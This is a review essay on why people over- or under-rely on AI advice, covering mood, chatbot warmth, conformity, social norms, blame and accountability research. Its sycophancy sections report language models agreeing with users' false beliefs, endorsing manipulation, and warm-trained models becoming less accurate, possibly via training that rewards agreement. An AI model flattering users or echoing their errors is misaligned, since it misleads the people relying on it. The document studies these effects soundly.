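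Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) found in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* that people judged identical assessments less favourably when they came from an algorithm than when they came from a person. Bigman and Gray's participants objected even to machine decisions with good outcomes. Neither result shows that emotion caused these reactions, because people can believe that a process is unfair, or that a good outcome was lucky, without feeling anything in particular.

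The experiments on unrelated moods are more informative. Anger about an earlier event contains no information about an adviser's accuracy, so if it changes how people use advice, the change cannot simply reflect what they knew about the adviser. But in the anxiety experiments, the mood worked partly by lowering people's confidence in themselves. The sceptic may be right that a belief is often the last step before a decision, but emotion can still affect the decision by changing that belief.

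To test this better with algorithmic advice, researchers would tell all participants how accurate the system is, pay them for correct answers and induce anxiety in some of them with something unrelated to the task. Participants would estimate the system's accuracy and their own before receiving advice. If anxious people followed more advice than calm people with the same estimates, those estimates would not fully explain the effect of anxiety. The researchers would also need to include some wrong advice to tell whether anxiety increased overreliance or reduced underreliance.

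### From passing moods to products sold on comfort

A passing mood and a lasting disposition can have similar effects but call for different remedies. A physician who is anxious because of a difficult shift might do better to postpone a decision, but waiting will not help someone whose attachment anxiety makes AI advice attractive every day.

How a system responds to a user's distress matters a great deal. Suppose a worried man asks a chatbot about a rash and reads that it is almost certainly harmless. The answer relieves his anxiety, which was his main reason to see a doctor. If the chatbot acknowledged his worry and then listed the signs that would require an examination, he could feel supported and still have a reason to check. Su's experiment suggests that comfort has limited influence, because emotional trust predicted adherence to advice only when the risk was low.

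Companies also sell comfort directly. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes early companion chatbots such as Replika, launched in 2017, as offering unconditional emotional validation. The review links emotional dependence on AI to loneliness and anxious attachment, so these products may attract the people most inclined to take an AI's advice.

If a product attracts people with high attachment anxiety, its users could rely on AI advice more than the general public does, even if the product changes no one's behaviour. Suppose 20% of a population has high attachment anxiety and gives AI advice a weight of 0.5, while everyone else gives it 0.3, so the population average is 0.34. If 60% of a companion app's users have high attachment anxiety, their average is 0.42. A company that tested its advice on the general public would then underestimate how much wrong advice would influence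 its users.

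## Human-like cues: warmth, flattery and apparent understanding

A chatbot's manner can also change how accurate people think it is. Suppose the physician asks a chatbot about a tracing, and the reply begins, "I can see why those early beats caught your attention." She may conclude that because the program can follow her reasoning, it must also be good at reading tracings. This would often be a sensible inference about a colleague, because people who can reconstruct an expert's reasoning usually know something about the subject. But a company can make a chatbot begin every answer with the same sentence, whether or not the answer is correct.

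A cue is evidence of accuracy only if it accompanies a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, so the odds that a given answer is right are 4 to 1. A physician assumes that it uses sympathetic wording in 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. When she sees such wording, she doubles the odds to 8 to 1, or an 89% chance that the answer is right. If the chatbot in fact uses sympathetic wording in every answer, the chance is still 80%.

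### Applying social rules to computers

Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber reported in 1994 that people apply social rules to computers. In one of their experiments, people used a computer for a tutoring session and then rated its performance. They rated it higher when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did, much as people soften criticism when they speak directly to the person they are criticizing.

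*We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviewed this and later research. People applied gender and ethnic stereotypes to computers, preferred computers that experimenters had arbitrarily labelled as teammates, and returned favours to computers that had helped them. Yet most participants denied that computers had a personality or deserved polite treatment. In a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Nass, people thought better of a computer that praised their work, even when they had been warned that the praise was unrelated to the work's quality.

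Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo argued in 2007 that people do this by applying their knowledge of humans, especially when they want to understand or predict a nonhuman thing or are looking for social connection. Participants' denials in the early experiments suggest that people can follow a social rule without believing the computer is like a person. A human-like appearance may not be necessary either, since one study that Chugunova and Sele cite found no sign that people react more socially to more human-like characters.

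In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming (2025) asked 410 people how far they attributed intelligence and feelings to a language model, and measured how much of its advice they accepted. People who attributed more intelligence to the model accepted much more advice, but those who attributed more feeling to it did not. If seeming intelligent increases reliance, a warm manner should increase it mainly when it makes a system seem more intelligent. The result is a correlation, though, so accepting good advice may also have made the model seem more intelligent.

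### An AI that seems to understand

*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* is named for a proposed reasoning error in which people who feel that an AI understands them also conclude that it knows the facts. The researchers tested part of this idea on 462 working adults who had recently used generative AI. Each participant answered six questions about which of two countries, such as Mexico or Japan, had the larger population in 2025. For each question, they chose a country, rated their confidence, read an AI's recommendation, and chose again.

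The AI always recommended the country that the participant had not chosen. For 230 people, the message recorded their choice, restated the question and gave the recommendation. For the other 232, the message began "I can see why you may have chosen" the country they picked, called that judgment understandable, and claimed to take their perspective into account before giving the recommendation. Neither version included facts about population.

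| | Neutral wording | Relational wording |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the advice was wrong | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| Switched when the advice was right | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Difference (points) | 2.1 | 7.1 |

The relational wording raised RAIR from 26% to 39%, multiplying the odds of a beneficial switch by 1.800 (95% interval 1.382 to 2.346). It also lowered RSR from 76% to 68%, multiplying the odds of a harmful switch by 1.507 (95% interval 1.200 to 1.891).

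These changes almost cancelled out. Participants' first answers were right in 1,777 of 2,772 cases, or 64%. If that share was the same in both groups, about 58% of final answers were right with either wording. Both groups would have done better to ignore the AI. It was right only 36% of the time because it contradicted participants' first answers, which were mostly right.

It is unclear whether the relational wording made people better at telling right advice from wrong. The difference between the two switching rates in the table grew, but the wording's effects on the two rates did not differ significantly. The effect on beneficial switching was 1.195 times the effect on harmful switching (95% interval 0.860 to 1.660, p = .289), so the wording could have increased beneficial switching considerably more, or harmful switching slightly more.

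Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. Because the AI always disagreed, its advice was right exactly when the participant's first answer was wrong. Participants who first answered wrong may have known less about the countries, and a friendly message may have more influence on people who know less. The friendly message would then increase beneficial switches more than harmful ones without helping anyone judge the advice better.

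The experiment cannot show that people became less sensitive to accuracy either. The messages gave no reasons and used the same wording for right and wrong advice, so participants could judge the advice only by what they already knew about the countries. The researchers recommend making the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the participant's first answer. Offering more than two options would also help. Someone with a wrong first answer could then receive either the right answer or a different wrong one, and researchers could compare how often such people accept each.

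The experiment shows that wording with no factual content can make people follow more advice, but it doesn't show why. The relational message was longer and more personal than the neutral one, and it also reassured people about their first answer. People may have found it easier to abandon an answer the AI had called understandable, regardless of how knowledgeable they thought the AI was.

People who thought the AI more socially intelligent also rated it as more authoritative and more reliable, as the halo account predicts. But they gave these ratings after all six decisions, so the ratings may partly reflect how much advice they had taken. The indirect effect of the relational wording on harmful switching through perceived social intelligence was not statistically significant (p = .092).

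### Warmth and the decision to verify

Participants in the halo experiment could not look anything up as part of the task. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether warmth still matters when people can check. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with four options and a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, in random order. Participants could question it further, search the web or use another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

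About half the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm, with a warmth rating of 4.78 on a seven-point scale, and the rewriting raised the rating to 5.66.

Warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mostly on the person. 82 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, while 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open these pages.

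Warmth did increase agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers (p = .030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth nudges people, without their noticing, towards a chatbot's answer when sources conflict. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large (p = .057), and the odds of agreement roughly doubled in both cases. Across all answers combined, the effect of warmth was not significant (p = .077). The results therefore fit a modest increase in willingness to follow any advice, as in the halo experiment, better than a special effect on wrong answers.

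The claim that people didn't notice the influence also needs better evidence. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them counted it against the chatbot. But people may notice an influence and still leave it out of a short written answer.

### Sycophancy

Warmth can make people accept advice that contradicts them, whereas a sycophantic system agrees with them in the first place. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* defines sycophancy as the tendency of language models to produce outputs that agree with the user's expressed opinions. Some definitions also include flattery.

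People who hear their own opinion repeated may not think of it as advice, and so see no need to check it. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Elsweiler and colleagues (2025) in which people failed to fact-check results that confirmed what they already believed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a further danger, that people take a chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation when it has only mirrored their belief.

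Suppose the physician is 80% sure that a tracing shows atrial fibrillation, and asks a chatbot, "This is atrial fibrillation, isn't it?" If the chatbot judged the tracing independently and was right 90% of the time, its agreement would justify raising her confidence to 97%. But suppose it agrees with 95% of users who are right and 80% of users who are wrong. Its agreement then justifies a confidence of only 83%. If she treats its agreement as an independent opinion, she will be nearly certain and have little reason to look at the tracing again.

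RAIR, RSR and the weight of advice would not capture her mistake, because they exclude cases in which the advice matches the first answer. The harm is that she did not get the correction a more accurate chatbot would have given her.

Researchers can detect this harm by measuring confidence as well as accuracy. In an experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Some chatbots gave feedback that confirmed the user's current guess, and others gave feedback that could disprove it. The researchers recorded whether people found the rule and how sure they became, because someone who sees only confirming examples can grow more confident without getting closer to the truth. They expected even an unmodified chatbot to raise confidence, since earlier experiments by Rathje and colleagues and by Sharma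 and colleagues had linked sycophancy to greater confidence.

Sycophancy can also affect decisions about other people. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues examined how people respond to sycophantic advice about personal conflicts. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, such advice can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship, while increasing their trust in the AI and their preference for it. Such conflicts often have no agreed right answer, so the study does not establish how often people followed wrong advice. But it suggests that users may have difficulty noticing the problem, because they trust the sycophantic system more.

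*When the market asks no price* reports that in the same study, language models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described manipulation or deception. It also cites a test called ELEPHANT, in which models supported whichever side was asking in 48% of moral conflicts. Two people in the same quarrel could each consult a chatbot and come away more convinced that the other was at fault.

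### Models trained to be warm

So far, this section has treated warmth as unrelated to accuracy. But warmth can mislead people if training a model to be warm also makes it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They rewrote the model responses in real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content as close as possible to the original, and trained each model further on the rewritten conversations.

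They expected the models to pick up other habits along with a warm tone. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so warm language in human writing may go together with reluctance to contradict, and a model that learns to write warmly may also learn that reluctance.

The researchers then compared each warm model with its original on questions with known answers. Warm models made more errors in all four sets of questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was 7.4 points when users simply asked the question. It depended on what else the user wrote:

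| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

If a worried man tells a warm chatbot that he feels low and is sure his rash is harmless, he may get a less accurate reply than someone who only asks what the rash could be.

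Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused most of the loss in accuracy. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. Warm replies were shorter, but the error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a general loss of ability does not explain the errors.

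All five models date from 2024, and companies may make newer models warm by other methods. When the researchers used written instructions instead of extra training to make three of the models warm, the drop in accuracy was smaller and less consistent. The size of the effect in current products is therefore uncertain.

The experiments on users compare warm and neutral versions of the same answers, so they leave out this loss of accuracy. In practice, a warm chatbot could make more errors, and users could also accept a larger share of them. Suppose a neutral chatbot is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and users accept half of its wrong answers. They then accept 10 wrong answers. If a warm version is wrong on 27 and users accept 60% of its wrong answers, they accept about 16.

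### Differences between responses to machines and to people

Chugunova and Sele reviewed 118 studies and found that people react less emotionally to computers than to other people, which suggests that they don't treat the two alike. People shared less money with automated partners in economic games and felt less guilty about exploiting them. When they delegated a task to an algorithm instead of a person, they enjoyed good outcomes less and were less angry about bad ones. Brain areas involved in working out what someone else is thinking were also less active when people interacted with computers.

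In one field experiment, chatbots sold financial services by telephone about as well as experienced staff when customers did not know they were talking to a machine. Identifying the chatbot at the start of the call reduced purchases by almost 80%. A persuasive manner may therefore lose much of its influence when people learn it comes from a machine. But participants in the halo experiment knew they were dealing with a machine, as ChatGPT users do, and a few sympathetic phrases still influenced them.

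The review appeared in 2020, before language models could hold long, fluent conversations. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 146 studies that compared people's responses to human and artificial partners who performed equally well. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, so many also predate current chatbots. In the table, a negative number means a weaker or less favourable response to artificial partners than to human ones.

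| Response | Difference (Hedges' g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Helping and sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Stated trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Social alignment | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

Social alignment includes matching a partner's movements and keeping a certain distance from them, as well as taking their advice. The near-zero estimate therefore doesn't show that people take equal amounts of advice from machines and humans. The result for trust in behaviour is more relevant, because it covers reliance on a partner under uncertainty.

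These findings count against the strong claim that people respond to machines as they do to people. They are less of a problem for the claim that a machine's manner affects how much people rely on it, because that claim is about the difference between a warm machine and a neutral one. A person can care little about a chatbot's interests and still take its sympathetic wording as a sign that it knows the answer.

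But the meta-analysis raises a difficulty for the halo account, in which people rely on a partner because it seems competent. People rated artificial partners as less competent but, on average, did not rely on them less. Some studies measured competence and others measured trust, so the comparison is indirect. Still, it suggests that rated competence may not predict behaviour closely, and that researchers should measure reliance itself when they test the effects of a system's manner.

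### From one user's impression to training on approval

At the individual level, the main process is attribution, in which people infer that an AI is knowledgeable because it appears to understand. Knowing more about AI may not prevent this. In the halo experiment, people who rated themselves as better at evaluating AI also reported checking its claims more often, but the experiment found no reliable evidence that the relational wording influenced them less.

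The user's phrasing can affect a system's accuracy, as can the system's conversational style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that both warm and original models made more errors when users added a wrong belief to the question. The physician can avoid this by asking "What rhythm does this tracing show?" without mentioning her own reading. If the system then gives the same reading, its agreement is stronger evidence that she is correct.

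Developers can expose millions of users to the same manner through training. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's replies and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people prefer. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* suggests that sycophancy can arise when this process rewards agreement as a form of helpfulness. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, also treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

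The raters' own overreliance could contribute. Suppose a user states a false belief, one reply corrects it and another politely agrees. If raters recognise the falsehood in 40% of comparisons and choose the agreeable reply in the other 60%, training on their choices teaches the model to agree with false beliefs, even though every rater would have preferred the correction after checking the facts.

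Companies that judge a model by user satisfaction have little reason to correct this, since people in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the sycophantic AI. Standard tests may also miss the problem, because the warm models did nearly as well on them as the originals. A developer could detect it by adding wrong beliefs and expressions of sadness to questions with known answers, then checking whether the model makes more errors than it does on the questions alone.

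## Other people: conformity, norms and accountability

A physician seldom decides entirely alone. Colleagues may see that she overruled an ECG machine's interpretation, her head of department may ask why, and a patient may sue. She may follow advice she thinks is wrong, or reject advice she thinks is right, because of how other people would react.

### Informational and normative influence

In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons why people go along with a group. People may treat others' answers as evidence of what is true, which is informational influence, or they may want approval or fear standing out, which is normative influence. For example, a physician who sees a normal rhythm on an ECG may change her mind when three colleagues read it as atrial fibrillation, because she thinks they are probably right. Or she may still see a normal rhythm but sign their diagnosis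 to avoid seeming difficult.

The best-known experiments on conformity are Solomon Asch's from the 1950s. Participants said which of three lines matched a fourth, after several people working for Asch had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of participants' answers followed the group, although the task was easy. When participants could write their answers privately, they conformed much less. Comparing public and private answers helps to separate people who have changed their minds from people who only fear disapproval, because those who have changed their minds will still give the group's answer in private.

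A machine can exert informational influence because its advice may be more accurate than a person's own judgment. Normative influence is harder to explain, because an ECG machine cannot disapprove of anyone. People may react as if it could, much as participants in Nass's experiments criticized a computer less harshly when they evaluated it on that same computer. Or they may worry about disapproval from those who bought the machine or monitor its use.

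### Conformity to an AI in moral dilemmas

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* adapted Asch's method to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The 165 participants, about 41 in each of four groups, answered 18 dilemmas. On 12 of these, the other answers they heard contradicted what most people consider right.

One group joined a video call with six people who were secretly working for the researchers and always agreed with one another. Two other groups heard answers from a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI. For one of these groups, the voice added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group answered without any influence. The first three groups said their answers aloud and then entered them on a private form.

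| Source of the other answers | Average distance from the reference answers (lower means more conformity) | Spoken answers that differed from the private form |
|---|---|---|
| Six people, no reasons | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

People who heard the human majority often gave one answer aloud and wrote down another, which suggests normative influence, but people who heard the AI almost never did. One participant who heard the AI without reasons explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." The paper concludes that when the AI gave reasons, it changed what people believed and influenced them about as much as the human majority did.

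The evidence that the human majority and the AI that gave reasons were equally influential is weak. The difference between them was not statistically significant, but its margin of error includes a difference of about 0.4, almost as large as the one between the human majority and the AI that gave no reasons. The six people also gave no reasons, so the experiment does not show whether a person offering the same moral arguments would have persuaded participants more than the AI did.

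The conformity index is also unclear. According to the paper, the reference answers came from the control group, which had heard no other answers, so a low score would indicate independence. But the paper's interpretation makes sense only if the reference was the unusual answer that the group or the AI gave. The comparison of spoken and written answers is more useful because it does not depend on this index. It suggests that people seldom pretend to agree with an AI when nobody else is pressing them to.

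### Following answers that are plainly wrong

Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so people who change their answers may have learned something. In *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, Liel and Zalmanson (2020) instead gave online workers simple visual tasks in which an algorithm's mistakes were easy to see. Their *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023) reports three studies with 1,085 people, in which workers followed wrong algorithmic recommendations in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks. The workers were less likely to follow identical recommendations that they thought came from people.

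That last result does not mean that machines exert more normative pressure than people do. The human advisers were not present, so disagreeing with them risked much less embarrassment than disagreeing with Asch's groups.

Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, looked directly for normative pressure in four studies with 1,445 crowd-workers who classified images. The workers could do the tasks perfectly without help, yet a substantial share followed wrong advice from an AI. Their discomfort at disagreeing with the AI partly accounted for this. Liel and Zalmanson attribute the pressure to the legitimacy algorithms have in workplaces and society.

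On crowd-work platforms, the client who posts a task can often refuse to pay for answers it considers wrong. A worker who recognizes a cat might still hesitate to call it one if an AI supplied by the client disagrees, in case the client uses the AI's answers to check hers. She could have this worry without treating the AI as a person.

However, discomfort can also be a sign of doubt. When an apparently competent system rejects an obvious answer, people may wonder whether they have misunderstood the question. A participant in the moral-dilemma experiment described feeling this way before rereading the question and deciding that the AI was wrong. Such doubt is informational influence, but a questionnaire about discomfort could record it as normative pressure. Researchers could separate the two by promising some workers that the client would never see where they had disagreed. If those workers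 conformed less than the others, fear of the client's reaction would explain some of the conformity.

Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large impact on real life, but this may hold only for easy tasks. In a 1996 experiment on eyewitness judgments, Robert Baron, Joseph Vandello and Bethany Brunsman found that raising the importance of being right reduced conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. A physician who is unsure about a difficult tracing may therefore defer to the machine more when a patient's life depends on the answer.

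In an interactive experiment reported in *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), participants followed AI advice that contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, even though their decisions had financial consequences. They often ended up worse off and also harmed third parties, so their own losses understate the total harm. Similarly, when a physician follows a wrong printout, most of the harm falls on her patient.

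### Social norms and anticipated regret

People also learn from colleagues whether using an algorithm is normal. Descriptive norms are what others do, and injunctive norms are what they approve of. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) tested whether descriptive norms affect regret about using AI. It cites a 2018 experiment in which seeing others use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning about its accuracy did.

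Kornowicz and colleagues asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. The employee notices that either colleagues or a manager usually consult a senior analyst, or that they usually consult an AI tool. The story then says which of the two the employee chose, and the client complains that the report is poor. Participants rated the employee's regret on a scale from 1 to 5. Combining the groups who observed colleagues with those who observed a manager gives these averages:

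| What others usually do | Employee asked the analyst | Employee used AI | Extra regret from using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the analyst | 3.19 | 4.32 | 1.13 |
| Use AI | 3.25 | 3.90 | 0.65 |

Employees who used AI regretted it less if others used it too. Kornowicz and colleagues conclude more generally that people feel more regret when they depart from a norm. But the averages show this mainly for people who used AI, since asking the analyst when everyone else used AI increased regret by only 0.06 points.

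Even when using AI was the norm, employees who used it felt more regret than those who broke with the norm by asking the analyst. An earlier study by Jonathan Bogard and Suzanne Shu found that people's preference switched to the algorithm once it was the norm. The two studies covered different subjects and measured regret differently, so it is unclear which result is more typical. Whether the employee had observed a manager or colleagues made no significant difference, perhaps because the story gave the manager no particular authority.

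Participants' written comments suggest two reasons why regret about using AI persisted. Many thought the analyst would have produced a better report. Some who had asked the analyst when AI was the norm also blamed the analyst for the failure, whereas participants generally blamed technology less than they blamed people. An employee who used a chatbot may therefore have to take all the blame for a mistake, rather than share it with a human adviser.

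This experiment measured imagined regret after a failure that participants could not prevent. It doesn't show how many would have chosen the AI, or whether they would have accepted its wrong answers.

### The asymmetry of blame

The blame a physician can expect for a mistake depends on what her hospital considers normal. If physicians there usually follow the algorithm, one who follows it and errs can say that anyone would have done the same, while one who overrules it and errs has to explain why she thought she knew better. Where physicians are expected to rely on their own judgment, one who errs by following the algorithm has more to explain than one who errs by overruling it.

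Suppose she and the machine disagree, so one of them is wrong. The table gives the blame she would face for each kind of mistake, in arbitrary units. She faces no blame if she turns out to be right.

| Standard practice | Blame for following wrong advice | Blame for overriding right advice | She follows the machine if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the machine | 10 | 40 | 20% |
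| No standard | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Use one's own judgment | 40 | 10 | 80% |

A physician who wants to minimize her expected blame follows the machine when she thinks its chance of being right is above F / (F + O), where F is the blame for following wrong advice and O is the blame for overriding right advice. If she wanted only to be right, she would switch at 50%. Where following the machine is standard, with F = 10 and O = 40, a machine she gives a 30% chance of being right brings an expected blame of 0.70 × 10 = 7 if she follows it and 0.30 × 40 = 12 if she overrides it. She therefore follows advice that she thinks is probably wrong. Where her own judgment is the standard, with F = 40 and O = 10, a machine she gives a 70% chance of being right brings an expected blame of 12 if she follows it and 7 if she overrides it, so she overrides advice that she thinks is probably right.

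A physician can therefore rely too much on an algorithm in one hospital and too little in another, even if her beliefs about it stay the same. Training her to judge its accuracy better would not remove either error.

She presumably also cares about her patient. If she counts the harm to the patient as 30 units for either kind of mistake, the switch points move to 36% and 64%. Concern for the patient reduces the distortion, but eliminates it only if blame is negligible by comparison.

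Hospitals may also notice a physician's mistakes more readily when she overrides the machine than when she follows it. Software can record every override, while a wrong printout that she accepted may look like any other diagnosis. If the hospital discovers only half of the mistakes she makes by following the machine, her expected blame for each falls from 10 to 5. Where following the machine is standard, the switch point then drops from 20% to 11%.

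The regret ratings in the consulting experiment suggest that norms may matter less than the invented numbers imply. If each point of regret above the scale's minimum counts as one unit of blame, the switch point for using AI is 60% where others ask the analyst and 56% where others use AI. Regret is only a rough substitute for blame, and the employee was choosing an adviser, not settling a disagreement. Still, the ratings suggest that in some jobs people expect to be blamed for relying on AI even when everyone does it.

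### When being answerable reduces errors

Blame distorts the physician's decisions in the table because she is held accountable for departing from standard practice. If she were held accountable for accuracy instead, she would have a reason to check the advice. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students who used an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as tracking the target, did not have the same benefit.

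This fits the attentional account of automation bias. Students who expect to be held accountable for the whole task, or for accurate decisions, have a reason to check the gauges that would reveal the aid's mistakes, while those accountable for tracking have a reason to watch the target instead.

The evidence from professional pilots is weaker. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. However, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Imposing accountability may have had little effect on the airline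 pilots because they already felt responsible for a safe flight.

Two other experiments on accountability had different results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable. If the groups were equal, each combination of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so the result needs repeating. In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, emphasising that users were responsible for the final decision did not help, but showing them candidates' scores on several factors instead of one overall score did.

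Being reminded that one is responsible for a decision is different from expecting to have to explain it. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn of it before they form an opinion, do not know what their audience wants to hear, and believe the audience cares about how they reach the decision rather than about a specific outcome. If people know what the audience thinks, they tend to adopt its view. A physician who must explain herself to a manager known to favour the machine may simply agree with the machine. She has more reason to examine the tracing if she must answer to a cardiologist with no known preference. Most of the research they reviewed concerned people answering to other people, and Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability and automation that little work has extended it to automated systems.

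### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People who must justify a decision may also welcome advice that supports what they already wanted to do. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants evaluated teachers and saw a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told them the prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert.

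In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

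These two experiments tested ordinary citizens. In the third, 1,345 civil servants again showed no special deference to the algorithm, but they did not show selective adherence either. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that discriminated against people without Dutch nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Officials may also have been more careful than citizens even before the scandal, or they may have been more aware of what the researchers were testing.

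These findings challenge the idea that people defer to machines in particular. They do not show that people check advice properly, because participants could have followed both the algorithm and the expert too often, at equal rates. In Skitka's flight experiments, students followed a computer's wrong instructions even though the gauges contradicted them. No student received instructions from a person, however, so they might have followed a human co-pilot just as readily. Both sets of results would make sense if people rely too much on convenient advice in general.

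Liel and Zalmanson did find that people conformed more to algorithms than to other people, but on simple visual tasks. Evaluating a teacher is more subjective, so people may see less reason to prefer an algorithm for it, as Castelo and colleagues' experiments suggest.

Selective adherence matters even if average reliance is reasonable. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 minority teachers and 100 other teachers. If officials accept 70% of the predictions about the first group and 50% of those about the second, they will wrongly mark down 70 minority teachers and 50 others. An audit of the algorithm alone would miss this disparity, because the algorithm made the same number of mistakes about each group.

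Dutch police officers were also selective in *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a realistic mock crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Officers who do this can stop some of a system's mistakes, but they will also reject recommendations that would correct their own mistakes.

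### Asking for reasons and assigning liability

An interface can strengthen or weaken fear of blame by asking users for reasons. Many programs ask users to explain an override but not an acceptance. Suppose a physician faces 25 units of blame for either mistake, and writing a justification adds a burden of 5 units in time and exposure to criticism. She then bears that burden whenever she overrides, even if she is right, which lowers the switch point from 50% to 40%. If the hospital asked for a reason whenever she and the machine disagreed, whichever side she took, the switch point would return to 50%. The program would need to record her own reading first to detect disagreement.

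No field experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared professionals who had to justify overriding an AI with those who did not. The closest strong evidence is a trial of simpler software by Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016). Some primary care clinicians had to type a justification, which would appear in the patient's record, when they prescribed an antibiotic for an infection that did not call for one. Their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%, while the control group's fell from 24.1% to 13.1%. Greater compliance was an improvement because the software was enforcing well-established guidelines. If a system were unreliable, the same requirement could discourage clinicians from overriding its mistakes.

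Evidence from courts suggests that a recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. A 2011 Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for defendants whom a risk score classified as low or moderate risk, and required judges to give a reason for departing from that recommendation. Alex Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation made judges more lenient beyond any effect of the score itself. She attributes this to judges being able to point to the recommendation if someone they release commits a crime. Because the same law introduced the requirement to give a reason, judges may also have followed the recommendation to avoid the effort of justifying a departure.

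At the system level, liability rules determine the legal consequences of each kind of mistake. In 2019, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that American malpractice law gave physicians an incentive to use AI mainly to confirm standard care, because a physician who follows unusual advice and harms a patient faces a greater risk of liability than one who ignores it. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table. If using AI becomes part of standard care, the law could begin to give physicians an incentive to follow unusual advice.

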